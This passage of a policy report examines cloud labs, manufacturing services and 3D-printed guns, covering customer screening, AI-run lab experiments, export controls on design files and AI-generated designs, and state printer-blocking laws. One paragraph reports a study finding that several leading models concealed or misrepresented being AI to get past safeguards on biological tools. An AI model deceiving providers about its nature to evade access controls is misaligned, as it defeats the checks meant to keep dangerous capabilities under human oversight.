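|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Whatever the owner can afford | Sometimes industrial machines | Automated laboratory instruments |
| Skill supplied | Some, through automation | Setting up, making and finishing | Carrying out the experiment, but not choosing a sensible one |
| Who else sees the job | Usually nobody | The company and any subcontractor | The lab's software and perhaps its staff |
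| Record | Whatever the owner keeps | File, payment and delivery address | Every programmed action and all the data |
| Who can refuse | Usually nobody, unless the printer has detection software | The company | The lab |

Somebody who wants a printed gun gains little by using a service instead of a home printer, and using one means that someone else sees the order. A service could help more with parts that need an industrial metal printer, because it could supply a machine the customer lacks. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen warn that governments under sanctions might use such services to obtain goods they can't import.

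Cloud labs could help with only part of a chemical or biological weapons programme. Brockmann and colleagues expect any contribution to be limited to development and testing, and think it highly unlikely that anyone could produce military quantities in a cloud lab undetected. Customers still need laboratory experience to set a sensible goal and anticipate what might go wrong. The paper describes scenarios rather than known cases of misuse.

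### What companies check now

There is little public evidence on how many cloud labs screen their customers. In April 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published an overview of 15 cloud labs around the world and how they might help people develop chemical or biological weapons, according to the summary in RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management*. Brockmann and colleagues say press coverage of the risk led at least some labs, which could mean two or most of them, to start screening the types of experiment customers request.

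The cloud lab industry is still small. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends screening requests, checking customers and agreeing on common standards, so that a customer whom one lab turns away can't simply try another. These measures would be easier to arrange now than after the industry has grown.

Companies that make DNA to order have much more experience of screening. Like manufacturing services, they receive a digital design and send back a physical product. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American efforts to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private companies began to work on preventing misuse. In 2009 leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs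 Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, its members agreed to screen both sequences and customers, keep records and follow guidelines for reporting suspicious orders to the authorities.

The US government has relied mainly on research funding to spread the practice. A 2024 White House framework required recipients of federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow its screening rules. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework counts cloud labs as suppliers when they distribute synthetic DNA. A lab that returns only data doesn't distribute any, so the rules seem to leave out much of what cloud labs do.

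A May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace even this framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government information page that is due for an update once the new framework is available. The order also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from an American advocacy group, urged the White House science office to work with Congress early on extending screening to buyers without federal funding. It also supported clearer authority from Congress to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines.

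*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that screening synthesis orders has become central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, but that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen them.

DNA screening is only a partial model for screening orders for physical parts. Software can compare a DNA order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, but it can't reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. For this reason, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues against relying on content filters in biological AI tools and proposes three tiers of customer checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. The argument is at least as strong for manufacturing services. A gun frame has a recognisable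 shape, but many weapon parts are ordinary, so a company may learn more from checking the customer than from inspecting the file.

### Experiments that AI systems have run

AI systems, not just people, can now send instructions to a cloud lab. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a cloud lab belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, with the aim of making proteins more cheaply for research and medicine. The model designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, one standard test protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698.

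In the technical paper on the same project, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that staff prepared and loaded the materials and bought ingredients the model had suggested. Partway through, staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every experiment, which probably accounts for some of the saving.

张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's prototype designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In one protein screen, the system selected a molecule that looked better, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Researchers still review the sequences and plans and supervise the robot.

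Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent a narrower chemistry task. Within limits set by people, the agent submitted measurements, interpreted the results, flagged failed experiments and ranked a group of oxidising agents. At the other extreme, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes a lab that takes plain-language requests from non-experts and runs experiments, including work with DNA, without human intervention. Its services have involved more than 9,000 separate hardware steps.

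Writing instructions for the lab may soon stop being much of an obstacle. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), an AI agent produced a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time, although the three labs were simulated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that such work has automated parts of the research cycle on particular equipment but has not produced a general scientist that can work unattended. It also cites a 2025 study in which models' ability to answer scientific questions didn't reliably carry over to laboratory work.

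Connecting the equipment is also getting easier. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a shared standard that lets AI agents operate both lab instruments and manufacturing machines. According to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard*, the standard cuts the time to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Users can also record facts about a machine that operators used to keep in their heads, so agents can use some of that tacit knowledge. The agents still need help from experts. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude recognise that some errors came from foam in the samples rather than a software bug.

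Most of the automatic checks in these projects test whether the equipment can do the job. Ginkgo's software rejected experiments that its robots couldn't carry out, and Google's looks for problems such as mismatched containers before it sends any commands. Neither program checks whether anyone should run the experiment. But since software already inspects every job before a robot moves, a lab could screen for misuse at the same step.

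### When an agent places the order

An agent can order far more work than a person can review. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures in six months, or about 160 a day, while OpenAI's announcement gives a total of more than 36,000. Even at one minute per mixture, a reviewer would need about 12 working weeks to check the smaller total. But the mixtures were all variations on one experiment, and the model could use only ingredients from a fixed list. A reviewer could approve the list and the limits once, then review again only when an order went beyond them. In this project a person had to buy any new ingredient, so a second review could take place at that point.

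The reviewer also needs to see how the steps or parts of a job relate to each other. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, argues that oversight is harder when it focuses on single steps or materials. Gault built a small prototype at a hackathon that analyses the whole experiment. Manufactured parts raise the same problem, since an assembly may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from its components.

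Agents also complicate customer checks. An agent has no passport or university post, so the company has to identify the person or organisation behind it, and it can't rely on agents to disclose that they are AI. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in biological software failed to keep agents out, largely because several leading models concealed or misrepresented that they were AI. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) raises similar concerns about permissions and monitoring on machines that use the new standard.

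Assigning responsibility may be the hardest of these problems. A user who asks an agent for a result may never read the order it places. The lab sees only the order and the AI developer sees only the conversation that led to it, so each could assume that the other has checked. Investigators could use automated labs' unusually good records to reconstruct what happened, but Brockmann and colleagues note that many countries' export laws also require proof of intent. Intent is harder to prove when a person has done little beyond the initial set-up.

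One answer is the arrangement that Liu and colleagues used, in which people set the agent's limits in advance. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent working unsupervised must also know when to defer to a human. If the person who sets the limits is also responsible for what happens within them, that person has a reason to set them carefully. The AI developer and the lab would still need their own checks, because that person may have bad intentions. Anthropic says it is developing further protections against misuse and will publish safety findings when it releases its standard openly.

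### Should screening be compulsory?

Voluntary screening penalises careful companies, which pay for the checks and may then lose customers to less careful competitors. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would reverse this, since firms that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies joined AI sceptics, biologists and former White House officials in calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Their letter was about DNA, and nobody has assembled a comparable coalition for machined or printed parts.

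Compliance would be hardest for small firms. A proper compliance programme needs clear responsibilities, staff training and regular reviews, and a small printing business may have nobody to run one. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen therefore want governments to provide practical guidance and training, especially for small firms and newcomers to defence work.

Customers would lose some confidentiality. A reviewer judging an order's purpose has to see more of the plan behind it, which may be an unpublished experiment or an unreleased product. The records that make misuse easier to investigate would also be worth stealing. Brockmann and colleagues warn that hackers could target the sensitive data that cloud labs already hold.

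Checks could also keep out the people these services are meant to help. Independent inventors and amateur biologists often have no institution to vouch for them, while a government's secret programme might use a real university as cover. Brockmann and colleagues therefore expect checks on affiliation to hinder individuals and small groups more than states. American policy is meanwhile moving towards wider access. The bill for a national network of cloud labs has sponsors from both parties, and NSCEB lists training future AI models among the network's uses.

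Matching the checks to the risk of each job would reduce these costs. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen propose risk profiles that take account of the technology, the product and the user, so that regulators don't treat every printed part alike. A service that prints plastic brackets might then have to keep only basic records. A service with industrial metal printers, or a cloud lab that handles dangerous organisms, would have to verify its customers and have a person review unusual orders.

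Some of the improvement may not need new penalties. A Canadian government evaluation of its biosecurity programme in 2014, which Brockmann and colleagues cite, found that raising awareness was a more cost-effective way to achieve compliance. Raising awareness suits companies that would screen their customers if they knew how, but it is unlikely to change companies that don't want to screen them. This is the best reason to make at least basic customer checks and records compulsory.

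## Can export controls cover design files and AI-generated designs?

Export controls already cover many design files. A company that emails a controlled drawing to a foreign factory generally needs a licence, just as it would to ship the finished part. US rules also require a licence to post a machine-ready gun file publicly online. The rules are much less clear about a design that an AI model generates for a user abroad, because officials wrote them for people and companies that already have the information and decide to send it. Even where the law is clear, requiring a licence doesn't remove copies of a file that people have already made.

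### What the controls regulate

An export control requires a company or person to get the government's permission before sending certain things to another country. Governments agree on lists of sensitive goods, and most lists also cover the information needed to make them. Forty-two states coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which divides this information into technical data and technical assistance. Technical data includes blueprints, design files and machine settings. Technical assistance means skills and know-how passed on through instruction, training or consulting. Emailing the drawing of a missile part would transfer technical data, while coaching a foreign engineer through a failed build of that part would be technical assistance.

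No list can name everything, so the regimes add catch-all clauses, which let a government control an unlisted item because of how it might be used. Wassenaar's clause applies to items that could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or military equipment in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. An ordinary bracket could therefore need a licence if it were going into an embargoed army's vehicles. But an exporter or official often can't tell what the buyer intends.

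The regimes differ in how directly they deal with 3D printing, as Grand-Clément and Reinertsen found in their May 2026 overview:

| Regime | Printers and powders | Design files and know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Certain high-end printers, their lasers and metal powders | Covers data and assistance related to listed items; publishes non-binding guidance |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (35 states) | No mention of printing, but may reach production equipment "specially designed" for listed items | Covers information related to listed items and to its catch-all clause; no public guidance |
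| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Metal printing equipment and related materials | Covers technical data and assistance, with a catch-all clause for unlisted items |

Wassenaar's members review their list every year, but disagreements have blocked some of the proposed changes. The EU usually copies the international lists, but its latest update went further than Wassenaar's because of that deadlock. The United States also acted outside Wassenaar in September 2024, when the Commerce Department added certain metal printers to its own list. Companies that work in several countries have to follow rules that no longer match.

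These lists all concentrate on expensive industrial machines and leave out the cheaper printers that hobbyists buy. A government could hardly license the export of every desktop printer without disrupting a large and mostly harmless trade. Export law therefore depends mainly on controlling the design files used in desktop fabrication.

The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 member states, many more than the smaller export control regimes. It regulates international transfers of weapons and their parts, but not how people make them, and it doesn't cover intangible transfers. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest discussing the problem at the treaty's meetings, since they include many states that don't belong to the smaller regimes.

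### The 3D Systems case

A company can break export controls by sending drawings abroad for a price quote. In February 2023 the American printing company 3D Systems settled with three US government departments over technical data it had sent abroad. Customers of its manufacturing service, Quickparts, had supplied drawings of parts, and staff emailed some of these to China to get quotes for making the parts there. According to the government, some of the emailed drawings were for military and aerospace equipment, and the company had no licence to export them.

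3D Systems agreed to a $20 million penalty from the State Department, which suspended half of it on condition that the company spend that money on compliance. The company also agreed to pay about $2.8 million to the Commerce Department, and up to $4.54 million to the Justice Department over allegations that it had broken the terms of government contracts.

The case shows that the authorities can enforce controls on design files when a company handles them. Quickparts had named customers, an email system and a parent company with money to lose. The case also suggests that carelessness may be the more common danger. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen cite a recent enforcement case of this kind and point out that firms may overlook details such as where a server is located or whether they have saved a file to the cloud.

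### Defense Distributed against the State Department

Quickparts sent drawings to particular recipients, but Defense Distributed wanted to offer its files to everyone, which led to a much longer dispute. On 8 May 2013, three days after the Liberator's files went online, the State Department asked the organisation to remove them. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, an appeals court opinion, Davis (2016) set out the department's reasoning: the files might be technical data for items on the US Munitions List, the department's list of controlled military goods, and posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, so Defense Distributed needed approval first. The organisation took the files down and applied for permission, but copies remained on other websites.

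Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015, arguing that the government was unconstitutionally requiring permission to publish. A district court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in September 2016. The appeals judges decided only that the district court could reasonably put national security ahead of the plaintiffs' constitutional interests for the time being. They didn't decide whether the files were protected speech.

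They were also concerned that a temporary order would have permanent effects. Any files that Defense Distributed posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever", according to the passage quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin* (2016). If the government then won the case, the files it gained the right to control would have already spread widely.

In April 2018 the government was still telling the court that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace", but later that month it reached a settlement, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that Defense Distributed could distribute its files immediately, and to issue a letter authorising it to publish certain files.

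The files went back online on 27 July 2018. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Washington State issued a temporary order against the State Department. In November 2019 the judge ruled that the department had not adequately explained the settlement. The ruling concerned how agencies must make decisions, and it again left the free speech question open.

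In January 2020 the government moved most non-automatic firearms, and the technical data for them, from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia won an injunction on 6 March that kept the files for printed guns under the State Department. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 27 April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision. Reason's *3D Printing* noted that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, played no part in the ruling. The Commerce Department took over the files on 26 May, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

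### What the Commerce Department rule covers

The Commerce Department added a specific control on gun files, so the states overstated the change when they argued that moving the files to the department "would effectively deregulate" them (quoted in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*). They were right, though, that the control is narrow.

US export rules normally exempt published information, meaning information that anyone can get and freely pass on. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, includes material in public libraries, at open conferences and on public websites. On its own, this exemption would let a person free a gun file from export control by posting it online. The 2020 rule therefore keeps a file for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under control if somebody posts it online in a form ready for a printer or CNC machine.

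The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies this exception to design files that ordinary software can turn into machine instructions with little or no extra work, according to its *FAQs Commerce Category I-III Firearms Rule* (2021). Anyone who wants to post such a file worldwide must apply for a licence, and the bureau's policy is to refuse because the posting would also reach embargoed countries. A violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million criminal fine. Files already online remain controlled, so anyone who reposts one needs a separate licence.

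The rule does not cover books, discussion of gun-making, or transfers between Americans inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) justifies these limits partly by the First Amendment and partly by the bureau's duty to control only what national security and foreign policy require. It also limits the exception to the parts that US law treats as a firearm. That last limit is odd for an export control, which is partly meant to help other countries enforce their own laws, because some of those countries also regulate barrels and other components.

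An April 2024 rule extended the exception's wording from one category of controlled firearms to four. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its licensing of firearm exports again in September 2025, but the regulation's amendment history, current to August 2026, shows no further change to the paragraph containing the exception.

Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020. It now screens visitors and excludes people outside the United States, according to the appeals court opinion in its case against New Jersey. The rule, or at least the threat of penalties, appears to have changed how the best-known American publisher of gun files operates. It has had much less effect on the worldwide supply of those files, because other people had copied them years earlier.

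### Are the files speech?

The Commerce Department argues that it can restrict machine-ready files without violating the First Amendment because they are functional. Unlike a book, they can cause a machine to make a gun. No appeals court has ruled on this argument as applied to the export rule. The closest decision concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state.

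In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. Krause notes that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

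Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't give the judges enough detail to apply this test. The complaint listed many types of file without explaining which ones the law prohibited or what ideas they expressed. The lower court had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but the company declined. The judges therefore left open whether design files for guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling still improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

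In August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit's decision contradicts a 2000 ruling by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. In that case, which also concerned export controls, a professor wanted to post encryption code on a website. The judges held that the First Amendment protects such code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. On this view, what the code can do matters only later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

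The petition also argues that gun files do nothing by themselves, because making the object takes further software, equipment, materials and human judgment. This describes fabrication fairly, but it is harder to reconcile with Cody Wilson's claim that his chatbot lets anyone make a gun, since a file does less to lower the barriers to making one when it leaves more of the work to its user.

New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). At the start of December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

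Even if a court agreed with Defense Distributed on this point, it might still allow the government to restrict the files. The Sixth Circuit sent the encryption case back to a lower court to weigh the government's reasons for the restriction. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a law against distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the code did. A government could make the same argument for restricting files used to make guns.

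### When a model generates the design

If a user in another country asks an American company's chatbot to design a controlled part and the chatbot returns a usable design file, the file is probably technical data. For most firearms, the US export control list covers technology "required" to develop or produce the item, and the guidance on the list doesn't require that technology to have a human author. A complete design for a controlled part would probably qualify, while a general explanation of how a slicer works would not.

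Many useful answers fall between these two. A chatbot that works out why a part keeps cracking is doing a consultant's job, and Wassenaar's definition of technical assistance includes consulting. But countries may disagree about whether a machine can provide "assistance" in the legal sense. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen find that countries already disagree about what counts as an intangible transfer even when only people are involved.

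The exemption for published information would protect a large share of chatbot answers, such as one that repeats a textbook's account of metal fatigue. But the exemption covers only information that somebody has already made available to the public. A new design doesn't count as published just because the model learned from published sources or sent the design to one user. The exemption is therefore weakest for original designs, which are also the answers most likely to help a user make something they otherwise couldn't.

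A developer could reply that a skilled engineer could have worked out everything in the new design from the same public sources. This argument is reasonable for a simple bracket, but accepting it for a missile part would turn the exemption into a very large gap in the controls, because engineers derive most controlled designs partly from published science.

The opposite is true of gun files. The Commerce Department's exception keeps machine-ready files under control even after somebody has posted them online. Giving a foreign user such a file through a chatbot might therefore still violate export controls, even though the user could already download it.

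It is also unclear who the exporter would be. The user asked for the design, the developer trained the model, and the company running the chatbot sent the answer. Sometimes another business has built its own product on the model. The company running the chatbot is most like the sender of an email, since its computers deliver the file. But a person who emails a drawing usually knows what it shows, while the company may deliver millions of answers that no employee reads.

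This lack of knowledge would be only a partial defence. The Commerce Department's guidance lists acting with knowledge of a violation as one offence and doing anything the rules prohibit as another, and the second doesn't mention knowledge. A company that ignored repeated warnings about its chatbot would be in a weaker position than one that had tried to block controlled designs and missed a few. Catch-all clauses are even harder to apply because they depend on what the user plans to do, which a chatbot can judge only from what the user says.

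The user can also be the exporter. An engineer who uploads a controlled drawing for a chatbot to check may be sending technical data to a server abroad, or to foreign staff who can open it. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen say it is still unclear whether and how the rules apply to IT providers and cloud storage. An AI agent collecting quotes from manufacturing services could repeat Quickparts' mistake with dozens of foreign factories in an afternoon. The firm using the agent would probably be responsible, as 3D Systems was for its staff.

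Export controls are hardest to apply to models that people run on their own computers. If somebody in Germany downloads an American model and asks it for a design, nothing crosses a border when the model produces it. The only export took place when the developer released the model, before the design existed. A government could try to control the model itself, but that would restrict a general-purpose tool because of a tiny fraction of its uses.

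The three situations compare as follows under US rules:

| | What the law clearly covers | What remains disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A file emailed abroad | Sending controlled technical data is an export and generally needs a licence, whoever made the file | How the rules apply to some cloud services and servers |
| A file posted publicly | The exemption covers most public information, but machine-ready files for a firearm, frame or receiver need a licence | Whether such files are protected speech, and how much conversion a file can need before it stops being "ready" |
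| A design generated by a model | A user who sends a controlled design abroad is exporting it in the ordinary way | Whether the model's answer is itself an export, who the exporter is, and whether a new design based on public sources counts as published |

The First Amendment makes the last row more uncertain. Under the Third Circuit's test, a court would ask who is communicating through the file. When a model writes printer instructions at a user's request, it may be hard to identify anyone who is expressing an idea. The user might instead claim a right to receive information, similar to the claim that members of the Second Amendment Foundation already make about Defense Distributed's files. It isn't obvious that such a claim requires a human author.

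### Can licensing work for information?

The best argument for extending export controls to AI-generated designs is that the current rules produce arbitrary results. If an American engineer needs a licence to email a missile part's design to a foreign customer, it makes little sense for a chatbot to supply an equivalent design without one. Companies would also have a reason to route sensitive work through AI systems if that removed the need for a licence.

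Hosted chatbots are also easier to regulate than anonymous file-sharers, because a small number of companies run the most capable models and hold user accounts and records. The Fifth Circuit recognised that controls on information have to work before publication, since nobody can retrieve a file afterwards. These companies have the technical means to refuse a request before anything is published.

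The first argument against export controls is that they do little to contain information that is already public. The Commerce Department accepted this argument for bayonets in 2020, when it reorganised its lists and dropped the specific control on bayonet technology. It explained in its guidance that the knowledge was so widespread that export licences were "unlikely to be effective". The department took the opposite view of gun files because of the harm they could do. But greater harm doesn't make a widely copied file any easier to control, and Defense Distributed said in its petition that its material had been downloaded millions of times.

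National rules also work poorly against designers spread around the world. The FGC-9 came from a German designer, so an American licence requirement was never likely to stop it. Such a requirement would be just as unlikely to stop a design from a foreign AI model.

Broad controls would burden many lawful users. If every answer about a strong metal part might count as an export, a cautious company would block foreign customers from ordinary engineering help or ask all its users to prove their nationality. Small manufacturers without their own specialists would lose the most.

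These objections are strongest for guns and much weaker for missile and nuclear equipment, because companies and governments hold most of the detailed designs for that equipment, and a person who gets one still faces controls on the machines and materials. A licence requirement there can be useful without stopping every copy, since it may be enough to delay a secret programme or force it to make another suspicious purchase.

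The most practical reform would therefore cover only hosted AI services and designs for the most sensitive listed items. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen recommend clearer definitions of intangible transfers, practical guidance for companies and research into software that could detect illicit files. Regulators could also specify who counts as the exporter when a model writes the design, so that one party is clearly responsible for the licence.

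## Can gun laws and printer-blocking rules work?

Gun laws can target the person who makes a gun, the regulated part, the design file or the machine. In 2026 New York and California passed the first American laws meant to make 3D printers block the printing of guns. Neither requirement is in force yet, and both depend on experts finding that the technology is feasible. Blocking could plausibly stop teenagers and casual makers who download a well-known file. It is much less likely to stop someone with an older printer or a new design, and it would probably block far more harmless prints than gun parts.

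### The maker

US federal law lets most people make a gun for their own use. The ATF says they may use a 3D printer if the gun is detectable, and that they generally need to put serial numbers on guns only if they make them as a business, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

Many states are stricter. Everytown counts eleven that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require serial numbers on them, according to an Associated Press article by Lieb (2026), *‘It’s not going to work’*. California allows only state-licensed manufacturers to print guns under *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (LegiScan, 2023). In New York, making an untraceable "ghost gun", or even an unfinished frame, is a felony under *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10* (Public.Law).

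AI makes little difference to these offences. Someone who prints an illegal gun is guilty whether the design came from a forum or a chatbot. But police have to find the gun first, which is hard when somebody prints it at home.

California also makes it a crime to knowingly aid, prompt or facilitate unlawful gun-making, including with a 3D printer. A forum member who coached someone through an illegal build could be guilty. Prosecutors would probably find it harder to convict an AI company, which rarely knows what a particular user is making.

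### The regulated part

Companies used to avoid federal controls on frames and receivers by selling nearly finished ones, often in kits, without serial numbers or background checks. The ATF's 2022 rule extended the legal definition of a firearm to many of these products, so their sellers now need a licence and must add serial numbers, keep sales records and run background checks on buyers.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the ATF's rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets the agency regulate at least some kits and unfinished parts that a buyer can easily complete. The Court did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

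Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation then took the constitutional questions back to Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas whose earlier ruling the Supreme Court had overturned. O'Connor ruled for them again on 17 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

The first of his two reasons was that the rule violates the Second Amendment by restricting the parts people need to make or repair their own guns. The government had compared the rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were about accidents and defective products, while the rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from owning them.

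The second reason was vagueness. To decide whether someone can "readily" finish a part, the ATF weighs eight factors, including the time, expertise and equipment required. O'Connor found that a maker can't tell from these factors when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. This is a problem for printed parts because a company can stop a print at any stage.

The injunction is narrower than the reasoning behind it. It stops the government from enforcing the challenged provisions only against Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members, and only for some of the company's products, including unfinished frames and a build kit. Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong" and expected the Justice Department to appeal promptly. The department had defended the rule in court even under President Trump. If higher courts adopted O'Connor's view of the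 Second Amendment, state limits on making guns at home would also be in doubt.

Even if the rule survives, it applies to businesses that sell parts, not to someone who prints a frame for personal use. It may even have made printing more attractive, as Everytown argues. Some governments therefore regulate parts that are harder to print. Since September 2024, Canadians have needed a firearms licence to acquire or import barrels and handgun slides, according to *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024).

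New York has also targeted factory-made guns, with a ban on selling pistols that people can readily convert into machine guns, which criminals now often do with a small printed part (Vielkind, 2026, *Gun groups sue over NY law*). Gun dealers who break the ban face a felony charge from 31 May 2027. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise the printed part, because the part would no longer fit the guns on sale. The National Rifle Association (NRA) and other groups have sued, arguing that the law effectively bans a popular Glock pistol that many New York police officers carry.

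### The design file

Laws on design files differ mainly in whether possession is enough.

| Place | What the law covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Singapore | Possessing files for 3D-printed guns | Criminal |
| United Kingdom | Possessing the files, when prosecutors use terrorism law | Criminal |
| New York | Giving files to people without the right licences; possessing them with certain intentions | Criminal (misdemeanor) |
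| New Jersey | Distributing files to unlicensed people in the state | Criminal |
| California | Knowingly distributing files, with exceptions | Civil lawsuit and penalty |

New York created its offences in the same 2026 budget as its printer law. A person may not knowingly give gun-making code to anyone who lacks either a state gunsmith licence or a federal firearms licence. Exceptions include cases where the sender reasonably believes that the recipient won't break these rules. Possessing the code is a crime only if the person intends to make a weapon illegally or to pass the code to someone who isn't allowed to have it.

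This is milder than an earlier draft. In April the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the proposal for "adding felony liability for simply possessing a file". EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) also notes that Colorado dropped a similar proposal because of First Amendment concerns.

The best argument for making it an offence to possess files for printed guns is that police can act before a gun is made, as the British arrests show. EFF replies that new charges won't keep the files from criminals and will discourage legitimate work. For instance, journalists and researchers who study printed guns may need to have the files.

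An intent requirement protects most of these people and people who download a file out of curiosity. Prosecutors have more to prove, but a suspect's chatbot conversations could supply the evidence. New York's approach is therefore better than a ban on possession alone.

### The machine

New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the state's printer law, which requires "blocking technology" that evaluates every job and refuses those that would produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The law also covers machines that cut material away, such as CNC mills. State agencies must convene a working group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state has nine more months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If everyone takes all the time allowed,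 the ban would start around the middle of 2029.

The state attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also sets a penalty of $5,000 per product for members of the gun industry.

California's law, AB 2047, is weaker. The Assembly approved the final version by 60 votes to 18 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and the governor signed it on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The legislature had removed several provisions, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. Earlier drafts would have banned sales of printers without blocking technology from December 2029, published a list of approved models, and made it a crime to disable the blocking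 in order to make guns.

The final text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), instead makes the sales ban depend on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the state's Department of Justice has two years to write its own requirements. The ban follows a year later.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
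| Became law | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who judges feasibility | A working group convened by the state | ASTM, then the state's Department of Justice |
| Likely start of the sales ban | Around mid-2029 | Up to three years after the state finds a suitable standard |
| If blocking isn't feasible | No rules until the working group changes its mind | The state can stop checking if ASTM has no standard by July 2029 |
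| Exemptions | Buyers with both gun licences and the attorney general's approval | Printers used only for entertainment props; the state may add others |

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law is "effectively neutered". He may be right about the outcome, but a standard doesn't have to require perfect detection. ASTM could specify how many known gun files a printer must catch and how many harmless ones it may refuse, and California would then have to decide whether that counts as feasible.

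Neither law takes away a printer that somebody already owns, and a great many unrestricted machines will be in homes before any ban begins.

### How a printer might recognise a gun part

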